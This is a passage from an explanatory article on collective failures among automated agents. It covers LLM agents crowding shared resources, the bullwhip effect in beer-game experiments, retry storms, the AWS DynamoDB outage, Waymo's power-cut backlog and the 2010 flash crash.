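min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

When all nine choose A, they complete six jobs and B does nothing. If seven choose A and two choose B, they complete eight. Without a way to assign roles, the agents could each choose at random. If each chooses A with probability 0.75, independently of the others, the possible outcomes are:

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Probability |
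|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 22.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 30.0% |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 11.7% |
| 4 or fewer | 5 or more | 6 or fewer | 4.9% |

The average is about 7.4 jobs, which is also the most that agents can achieve by choosing independently with the same probability.

By the two tests for sorting failures, the agents' unanimous choice of A looks like localised reasoning. A conflict of interest doesn't explain it, because if the other eight choose A, an agent that joins them has a 6 in 9 chance of success, while one that chooses B is certain to succeed. Lack of information doesn't fully explain it either. The agents with the recovery explanation knew both capacities, and Haiku agents still all chose A when the researchers told them that nine agents remained.

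More careful reasoning might not be enough, though. If all nine agents work out that B will be empty and switch to it, they complete only two jobs. Agents with the same model and prompt have the same probability of choosing each server, so they need to differ in some way to divide the work reliably.

The researchers repeated the final round with five models, including two that reasoned at medium effort, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the five sent almost every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs.

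Crowding onto one server did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had an extra round. But when the researchers reduced server A's capacity to three, sharing the success record lowered Luna's average from 4.7 completed jobs to 3.8. The agents had used both servers more evenly before they learned that A worked.

### Giving each agent a different number

Agents can break the symmetry with private random numbers. Ezaki and colleagues tested this by adding an unexplained number between 0 and 1 to each prompt. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others they received different ones. Both arrangements used the same prompts across the whole experiment, so only the grouping differed.

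| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The table gives the average number of jobs completed. Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when agents shared a number and in 158 when their numbers differed, so its overall preference barely changed. But with a shared number, agents in the same group tended to choose the same resource. Seven of the 24 Sol groups sent most of their requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

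Haiku did not use the numbers without a rule. When the instructions sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A, Haiku and Sol followed them exactly and completed an average of 7.46 jobs. A looser rule that let the other agents choose freely helped Haiku but hurt Luna, because many of Luna's free agents also chose B. Even when every agent follows the strict rule, the average stays below eight jobs because how many agents draw a low number varies. Guaranteeing the best split requires assigned roles or some other way of linking the agents' choices.

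Giving agents different inputs helps to vary their choices only if the inputs differ in the part that the model uses. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents in groups of four decided separately whether to participate, with a target of one-third participating. The group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and the target. If each agent had a one-third chance of participating, the average loss would be 0.056 if they chose independently and 0.222 if all four always made the same choice.

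Each agent's prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits with no stated purpose. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly behaved as if they divided the identifier by its maximum value and participated if the result was below one-third. When the four agents shared an identifier, they all made the same choice in about 90% of groups, and the loss was about 0.2. Giving the agents separate random identifiers or numbers reduced the loss to between 0.041 and 0.051.

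The researchers then gave each agent a different identifier of a common type that begins with its creation time. All four identifiers had the same leading digits, so they all counted as low under this rule. More than 90% of agents participated, and the loss rose to almost 0.4. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently didn't fully solve the problem with shared identifiers, since more than 60% of groups remained unanimous. A designer would therefore do better to generate separate random numbers in ordinary code and tell the agents how to use them.

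### The warning that kept drivers on the crowded road

Warning agents that others will follow the same advice might also spread them out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with 50 agents who repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road that carries *n* of the *N* drivers takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey.

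The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and each could see its own recent travel times. The researchers varied the daily message to all agents:

| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

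With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. Agents that had shared a slow road drew the same conclusion from the experience, so choices can line up even without a public report. With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on one road because they expected a rush to the other, but that rush never came. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the busy road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by being the only one to switch. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds.

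Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The five warned agents avoided the road that slightly too many of the others preferred.

Human groups split almost evenly between the roads, whether they were given the travel times or the warning. They averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If these agents had been driving for customers, those customers would have had the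 longer trips.

The format of shared information can change whether agents act together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. Each agent read where the others were, then moved forward, stayed or moved back. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered together in all 12 runs when they read a short numerical summary, and in none when they read a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did the opposite when they used the larger of the two step sizes. The agents had no goal, so gathering was neither a success nor a failure. But the result suggests that a designer can't predict crowding from the model or the message alone.

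All four experiments come from the same three researchers and use simple, artificial tasks. Response rates varied between runs of the server experiment even though the prompts were identical, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

### Do more capable agents crowd more?

Mori and Johnson tested LLM agents in small versions of the El Farol problem. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by fair coin toss would exceed it in 31.25%. The larger models included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the personalities assigned to agents and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Personality clearly affected the results. With three agents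 and room for one, groups of optimists exceeded capacity in 89% of rounds and groups of cautious agents in 25%.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) bases the broader claim in the title on seven agents that run on very small models. Each model reads recent demand and predicts demand in the next round, and separate code turns the prediction into a probability of trying to use the resource. Johnson compares five types of population, from identical agents that don't learn to varied agents that learn and form groups. When the capacity *C* is less than about half the number of agents *N*, the simplest population overloads the resource least often. Above that capacity, the most sophisticated populations do best.

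The problem with this comparison is that Johnson says the agents know neither *C* nor *N*, but gives each agent in the simplest population a probability of exactly *C*/*N* of trying to use the resource. This makes their average demand equal to capacity. The more sophisticated agents also benefit from *C*, which the outside code uses to interpret their predictions, but nothing sets their average demand equal to capacity.

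A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Compare Johnson's baseline with seven agents that always toss a fair coin, whatever the capacity:

| Capacity | Overload if each tries with probability *C*/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-tossers, which have no intelligence, variety or learning, do worse than the baseline up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards. Johnson's most sophisticated populations overtake the baseline at the same point. Any population whose demand stays near half its size would show a similar crossover, and Johnson reports that demand in the most sophisticated population stayed around three or four. The crossover is therefore weak evidence about intelligence.

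The overload rate also doesn't measure unused capacity. With a capacity of six, the coin-tossers almost never overload the resource, but they leave about 2.5 places unused in an average round. Johnson's comparison between learning agents with and without groups is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the baseline. Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and increased it slightly when capacity was plentiful.

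Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give the cars identical, cheap software. That would work only if the software had the ratio of stations to cars and each car made its own random choice. Without that randomness, cars running the same software could all arrive at once.

The road experiments don't show a simple effect of capability either. Turning on reasoning stopped GPT-5.4 mini agents from getting stuck on one road, but GPT-6 Luna agents with their default reasoning got stuck even without the warning.

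### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's own account, *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that their choice is the safest. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

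Here the overloaded resource was the capacity to answer requests. An occasional check is a sensible precaution for one car, and separate cars normally send their requests at different times. The power cut gave many cars the same reason to ask at once. Suppose a service can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives two. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute for ten minutes, 200 requests pile up, and clearing them takes another 25 minutes after demand returns to normal. Meanwhile, the waiting cars may be blocking the road.

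A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator treats each car as independent. The requests are also related, since one confirmation that a junction's lights are out could in principle serve every car approaching it. Three days after the outage, Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

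## How do delays turn small disturbances into large ones?

Waymo's backlog built up because many cars asked for help at the same moment. A delay between an action and its effect can also overload a system, even when its agents neither copy one another nor compete for anything. An agent that keeps correcting before its earlier corrections have taken effect will correct too much. The next agent may mistake the excess for a real change and overcorrect too.

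Supply chains are the standard example. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) describe the bullwhip effect, in which a firm's orders tend to vary more than its sales and the variation grows with each step away from the customer. Their article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, gives the example of Pampers nappies. Retail sales fluctuated only moderately, but the variability of distributors' orders surprised executives at Procter & Gamble.

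### The beer game

In the 1960s, researchers at MIT developed a classroom game that reproduces the effect. Four players each run one firm in a beer supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor or a factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders from stock and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain. New beer takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to minimize its total cost, but the players are not allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

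Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which appeared in a journal two years later, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives. Customers bought four cases a week at first, switched to eight in week five, and never changed again. The table gives averages over the 11 games:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
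| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

The teams' costs averaged $2,028. The minimum possible cost was too hard to compute, so Sterman simulated four firms that all followed one simple ordering rule and searched for the settings that gave the lowest cost. With those settings, costs came to $204, so the minimum can't be higher. The rule used only information the players had, although Sterman chose its settings by testing them against the actual demand. Most of the tenfold gap therefore seems to come from local reasoning rather than missing information.

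The players' main error was to neglect beer they had already ordered. Sterman estimated that they took account of only about a third of it. Suppose a factory is 30 cases short and orders two-thirds of its shortage each week. A manager who ignores the beer on its way will order 20 cases a week for three weeks before the first delivery arrives, and will receive 60 cases to fill a shortage of 30. One factory manager in the study followed almost exactly this rule. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases.

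One careful player could dampen the swings. At another factory, the manager counted all the beer on order, and the factory's orders varied less than its distributor's.

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise followed by a fall, and many blamed the customers for their losses. Few suggested that the players' own decisions had caused the swings.

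### Amplification without mistakes

Sterman's players made an error, but the bullwhip effect does not depend on one. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* analyses four causes that can operate even when every manager is rational:

- **Demand signals:** A manager who sees sales rise expects them to stay higher, and orders extra to cover the wait for delivery.
- **Rationing:** If a supplier shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders, customers ask for more than they need and cancel later.
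- **Batching:** Each order has a fixed cost, so firms order rarely. A shop that sells four cases every week but orders every fourth week turns steady sales into orders of 16, 0, 0 and 0.
- **Price changes:** Customers stock up during a discount and buy little afterwards.

The response to demand signals is enough to produce the bullwhip effect, even without the competition that rationing involves. Chen, Drezner and colleagues calculated how large the effect must be in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000).

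Suppose a retailer forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks of sales, and tries to keep two weeks' worth of beer in stock or on order because delivery takes two weeks. Sales are normally 10 cases a week, but one week they reach 15. The average rises by one case, so the target rises by two. The retailer orders 17 cases, 15 to replace what it sold and two to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by two, and the retailer orders only 8. The wholesaler therefore receives orders ranging from 8 to 17 cases, although the retailer's weekly sales ranged only from 10 to 15.

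With a delivery time of *L* weeks and an average over *p* weeks, the rule is

order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest sales − (*L*/*p*) × sales *p* weeks earlier.

If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

For *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.12, so the retailer more than doubles the variance even though it accounts for every case on order. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least this high for firms that also hold safety stock based on their recent forecast errors.

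The next table extends the example to a chain of four firms, each with a two-week delivery time. It shows the lower bound on the variance of each firm's orders, as a multiple of the variance of customer sales.

| Firms from the customer | Each firm sees only its neighbour's orders | Every firm sees customer sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 9.3 |

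In the middle column, each firm multiplies the variance by 2.12. In the last column, all the firms use the same forecast of customer sales, so the formula applies once to the total delivery time, which is eight weeks at the fourth firm. Sharing sales data more than halves that firm's bound but doesn't eliminate the amplification, because every firm still adjusts its target whenever the forecast changes.

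The middle column may understate the problem. If all four firms follow the ordering rule above exactly, the last firm's orders vary about 38 times as much as sales. Each firm's orders rise and then dip five weeks later, and the next firm's rule amplifies this pattern more than it would random variation.

The formula assumes that sales are independent from week to week and that a firm can return unwanted stock for free, so its orders can be negative. If each week's sales have a correlation *ρ* with the previous week's, the two added terms are multiplied by 1 − *ρ*ᵖ, which makes little difference for *ρ* = 0.5 and *p* = 5. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would reduce the ratio for one firm to 1.22, but the firm would respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

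A firm that already knew the pattern of demand would not need to update a forecast. It could keep a fixed target and reorder exactly what it sold, so its orders would vary only as much as its sales, a ratio of 1. Croson and Donohue (2006) tested this with human players in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*. They removed the usual operational causes and told every player how likely each level of demand was, but the bullwhip effect remained. The effect was smaller but did not disappear when players could also see one another's stock, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recounts.

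### LLM agents in the beer game

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran a similar test with LLM agents. Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8, and its distribution was known. Each arrangement of agents played 32 games of 20 rounds. The table gives the median variance of orders when all four agents ran on the same model, alongside earlier results from people at two universities:

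| Players | Local information only | Stock and backlogs shared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, two studies | 20.5 and 30.9 | 17.6 and 19.8 |

Customer demand of this kind has a variance of only 6.7, so even the agents with shared information placed orders that varied more than demand. Like Sterman's players, the agents gave too little weight to goods already on order.

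When agents did not share information, upgrading any one agent above the retailer to a reasoning model lowered that agent's own costs but raised the chain's total costs above those of a chain with no reasoning model. Jiang and colleagues blame this partly on self-interest. But they gave each agent the goal of minimising its own costs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents with a shared goal would behave selfishly.

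Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used the original pattern of four cases a week followed by eight. They played 30 games of 25 weeks with each model:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
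| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the task | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's costs were reportedly 33% lower than those of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower before any training. These percentages imply student averages about 1,000 apart, so the comparison with people is rough. The agents were also unreliable, which average costs don't show. The same agents facing the same customer demand placed different orders from one game to the next, and the differences grew up the supply chain and over the weeks. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week, so the variation must have come from the agents. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 samples for each decision did not solve the problem, which suggests that the agents lacked a stable ordering policy.

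Telling all the agents the current customer demand reduced costs by between 7% and 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, much more, but the more advanced models did worse with the extra material than with current demand alone.

A cap on each agent's spending prevented the most extreme orders and cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Training Qwen-3 4B helped only when a single model learned from the experience of all four positions. When a separate model was trained for each position on that position's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to system-wide cost information, but the best version of the shared training also scored each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. Pooling experience from the four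 positions may therefore have mattered more than rewarding agents for lowering the chain's total cost.

### Retry storms

Software often repeats a request that gets no answer, because messages sometimes get lost and trying again usually works. But if the first request is still waiting in a queue, the retry adds a second request for the same work.

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It handles them in order of arrival and can hold 5,000 in a queue. Each sender gives up on a request after two seconds and tries again, up to three more times.

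Suppose the server stops for ten seconds. When it restarts, the queue is full, so a new request will wait five seconds. Senders give up after two seconds and try again, so each request turns into four, and 3,200 requests now arrive every second. This keeps the queue full. The server has recovered and works at full speed, but on requests that senders have already abandoned, so nobody gets an answer in time.

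Without retries, the queue would shrink by 200 requests a second, and new requests would get timely answers after about 15 seconds. With retries, the queue can't shrink until new requests fall below 250 a second, even though the server easily handled 800 a second before the stoppage. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in 2021. The overload outlasts its trigger because of self-reinforcing feedback, in which the response to the overload (here, retries) keeps it going.

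Random waiting helps when many senders fail at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 programs lose their connection to a server that can accept 100 new connections a second. If each program tries again after exactly one second, 100 connect and the other 900 try again a second later. Connecting everyone takes ten seconds and 5,500 attempts. If each program instead waits a random time of up to 20 seconds, about 50 try each second and nearly all of them connect at the first attempt. The average wait is longer, but the server has far fewer attempts to reject. Random waits keep the programs from all acting at once, much like the LLM agents that divided their jobs better when each had a different random number.

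Random waiting would not help the server with the full queue, however, because spreading out the requests would still leave 3,200 a second. A limit on retries would work better. If senders could retry no more than 10% of their requests, the load would be at most 880 a second, and the queue would clear.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A stale check and an overload that outlasted its trigger both contributed to a major failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

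DynamoDB is a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. A component called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of which addresses to list. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. The outage began as follows:

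1. One Enactor picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force, and started to apply it. Unusual delays then forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took the newest one and quickly applied it to every address record.
3. The faster Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
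4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, the record lost all its addresses, and programs could no longer find DynamoDB.
5. The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand, and they had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran but stale by the time the Enactor acted on it. A check at the moment of overwriting would probably have prevented the outage. The Enactors also all had the same aim, so the outage was an information failure under the two tests for classifying failures.

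Delay first caused an error, then amplified it in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, which depends on DynamoDB. During the database outage, these leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the software tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

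The original fault was gone, but the software still could not make progress. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 AM, they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM, about three hours after DynamoDB recovered, every physical machine had a lease again.

The backlog then moved to the system that connects new virtual servers to the network, which did not return to normal until 10:36 AM. Meanwhile, another automated system put new servers into service before their connections were ready. These servers failed some health checks and passed others, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers restored the healthy capacity at 9:36 AM by turning the safeguard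 off.

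## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and what could each trader see?

Like Amazon's outage, the 2010 flash crash resulted from automatic rules that work well on most days. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share prices fell by more than 4% in about seven minutes and regained most of that within half an hour, with no news to explain either move. The futures exchange recorded every trade and the account behind it, which let researchers compare what traders did with what they could have known.

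### Futures, order books and fast traders

An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, in this case the S&P 500, which covers large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell futures as a hedge, because the sale makes money if share prices fall. The most heavily traded contract of this kind is the E-mini, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each E-mini was worth about $55,000 in May 2010. Investors can also invest in the same index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges.

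The exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. Its depth is the number of contracts on the list. A market order trades at once at the best price available, while a limit order has a set price and may have to wait. The CME published the sizes and prices of waiting orders for ten price steps on either side of the last trade, but not who had placed them.

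Market makers buy from people in a hurry to sell, resell to people who want to buy, and earn the small difference in price. They try to hold little because they lose money on their holdings if the price falls. High-frequency traders do something similar but trade far more often, using computers that react in thousandths of a second. Nobody in the E-mini market had to keep offering to buy, so its liquidity (how easily people could trade in quantity without moving the price much) depended on traders choosing to do so.

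### The afternoon of 6 May

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Their staffs published the main official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, in September 2010. All times below are New York time.

Traders had been nervous all day about Greek government debt. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The official report does not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

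High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of these contracts, as did investors who meant to keep them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold SPY or individual shares, which passed the selling on to the stock market. By 2:40, the S&P 500 was down 4.35% on the day, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

The E-mini then fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. The high-frequency traders that had bought earlier were now selling too, largely to one another because there were few other buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

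By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth that morning. A CME safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter and cancel orders, and trading resumed with an auction. Prices steadied and then began to rise. By this point, the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts.

Many individual shares were still falling. Most automated trading firms had paused, and some then withdrew from the market. Firms that normally fill small investors' orders from their own holdings sent those orders to the exchanges, where few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the fall, and most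 shares had recovered too.

### What each participant could see

Each group followed a rule that makes sense on an ordinary day:

| Participant | What it could see | Rule | Why the rule usually works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sell program | Prices, the E-mini order book, recent volume | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume at any price | A seller that stays a small part of the market rarely moves it much |
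| High-frequency traders | The same data, and their own holdings | Trade just ahead of small price changes and never hold much | They can usually resell within seconds |
| Market makers | The same data, and their own holdings | Buy when others sell, up to a limit | Most dips caused by a hurried seller soon reverse |
| Arbitrageurs | Prices in both markets | Buy where the index is cheap and sell where it is dear | The two prices nearly always come back together |
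| Automated firms trading shares | Price feeds, and their own losses | Pause when prices move unusually far | A sudden move often means faulty data or news the firm has missed |
| Small investors with stop-loss orders | Whatever they knew when they placed the order | Sell if the price falls to a set level | It limits losses without constant watching |

Only the seller knew that so much of the selling came from a single order, that more than half of that order was still to come, and that it was a hedge. To everyone else, the same trades could have come from many investors reacting to bad news from Europe. A trader who thinks a fall reflects news has little reason to buy, even at a price that would have looked cheap five minutes earlier.

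The automated firms made correlated choices, like the Waymo cars that all requested help during the same power cut. A single firm that pauses to check its data loses little and barely affects the market, but when most firms pause together, small investors have almost nobody to trade with.

Some of the public data was also stale. According to ForexLive (2010), a committee advising the two regulators reported that New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, for over five minutes starting at 2:44. A firm comparing those quotes with fresher prices elsewhere would have seen discrepancies that looked like faulty data, and so would have had good reason to stop trading.

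### When volume is mistaken for liquidity

The sell program had price information, but its rule did not use it and instead took recent volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. This was localised reasoning because the rule did not account for how other traders would respond to the program's own sales.

Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 E-minis had traded each minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. It actually averaged about 2,700 a minute between 2:32 and 2:45, five times as fast.

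Volume counts every trade, including those between traders who intend to resell within seconds. Suppose 30,000 contracts trade in a minute, but investors who mean to keep them buy only 3,000. A program that sells 2,700 contracts in that minute keeps to 9% of volume, but its sales equal 90% of what those investors buy.

Resales can also speed up the program. In a simple constructed model, other business accounts for 6,000 trades a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the original sale. Volume then follows the rule

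next minute's volume = 6,000 + 0.09 × *m* × last minute's volume.

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,600 | 590 |
| 5 | 10,900 | 980 |
| 9 | 31,600 | 2,840 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The loop grows with each round once *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11. Nobody has measured *m* for 6 May, and other investors were also trading more as prices fell, so resales were probably only part of the rise in volume. But high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and that volume could have prompted the program to sell up to 2,400 more.

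### Sixteen accounts that kept to their habits

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these traders had behaved unusually, using confidential records of every E-mini trade during stock-market hours from 3 to 6 May. The records showed the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second, and which side had accepted an order already waiting.

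More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days, and the researchers sorted them by behaviour. They counted an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day but held very little compared with what it traded. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They assigned these two labels using only trading from 3 to 5 May, so an account's behaviour on the day of the crash could not change its label.

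Accounts whose net buying or selling over a day was at least 15% of their trading volume counted as fundamental buyers or sellers. These were probably institutions investing for the longer term. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts counted as small traders. The rest were opportunistic traders, who probably included the arbitrageurs.

High-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume before the crash, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell on 6 May, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the difference. To absorb it, high-frequency traders and market makers would have had to hold several times as many contracts as they ever had that week.

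The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings, second by second, with price changes in the same second and in the 20 seconds before it. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and they soon returned to holding almost nothing. This pattern did not change detectably while prices were falling on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did. For the high-frequency traders, only one of about two dozen estimates differed significantly from ordinary days, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

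High-frequency traders routinely took the last orders at a price just before it moved. From 3 to 5 May, they made about 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 such sales before the highest buying price dropped. This normally costs slower traders a fraction of a $12.50 price step on each contract. On 6 May, the same habit had a larger effect. Shortly before trading paused, high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell significantly further. The sale was small by their standards but nearly twice what buyers were still offering to take when trading paused.

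The data covers only completed trades, so it can't show who cancelled the buy orders that disappeared from the book. It shows that the 16 high-frequency accounts traded in the same way as before, but not whether they also kept offering to buy as before. Kirilenko and colleagues note that these accounts may represent only some high-frequency strategies.

This suggests that these traders neither panicked nor abandoned a duty, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. An unchanged trading rule can add to a crash if the market around it changes, and checking each firm for unusual behaviour would miss that. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

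### Disputes over the official account

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, argued that the E-mini went on absorbing orders in an orderly way while share trading was in crisis. It pointed out that between about 2:45 and 2:50, the E-mini's price range within a minute fell to as little as a fifth of SPY's. But most of that period came after the five-second pause, when the E-mini was already recovering. The same comparison found similar ranges in the two markets earlier, so it is weak evidence that the futures market was orderly during the steepest part of its fall.

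Others defended the seller. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes the order as "large but basically unremarkable" for a company that had made similar trades for decades. The official report says it caused the largest change in any E-mini trader's daily position that year. Both could be true, since a trade can be routine for a company and still very large for the market that day. The order was also less than 2% of that day's E-mini volume, but it is a mistake to use volume to measure what the market could absorb, as the program did.

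Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined the seller's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Nanex, a market-data company, had argued that the seller never used market orders. In that case, the program would only have offered contracts and waited for buyers, which puts less direct pressure on the price.

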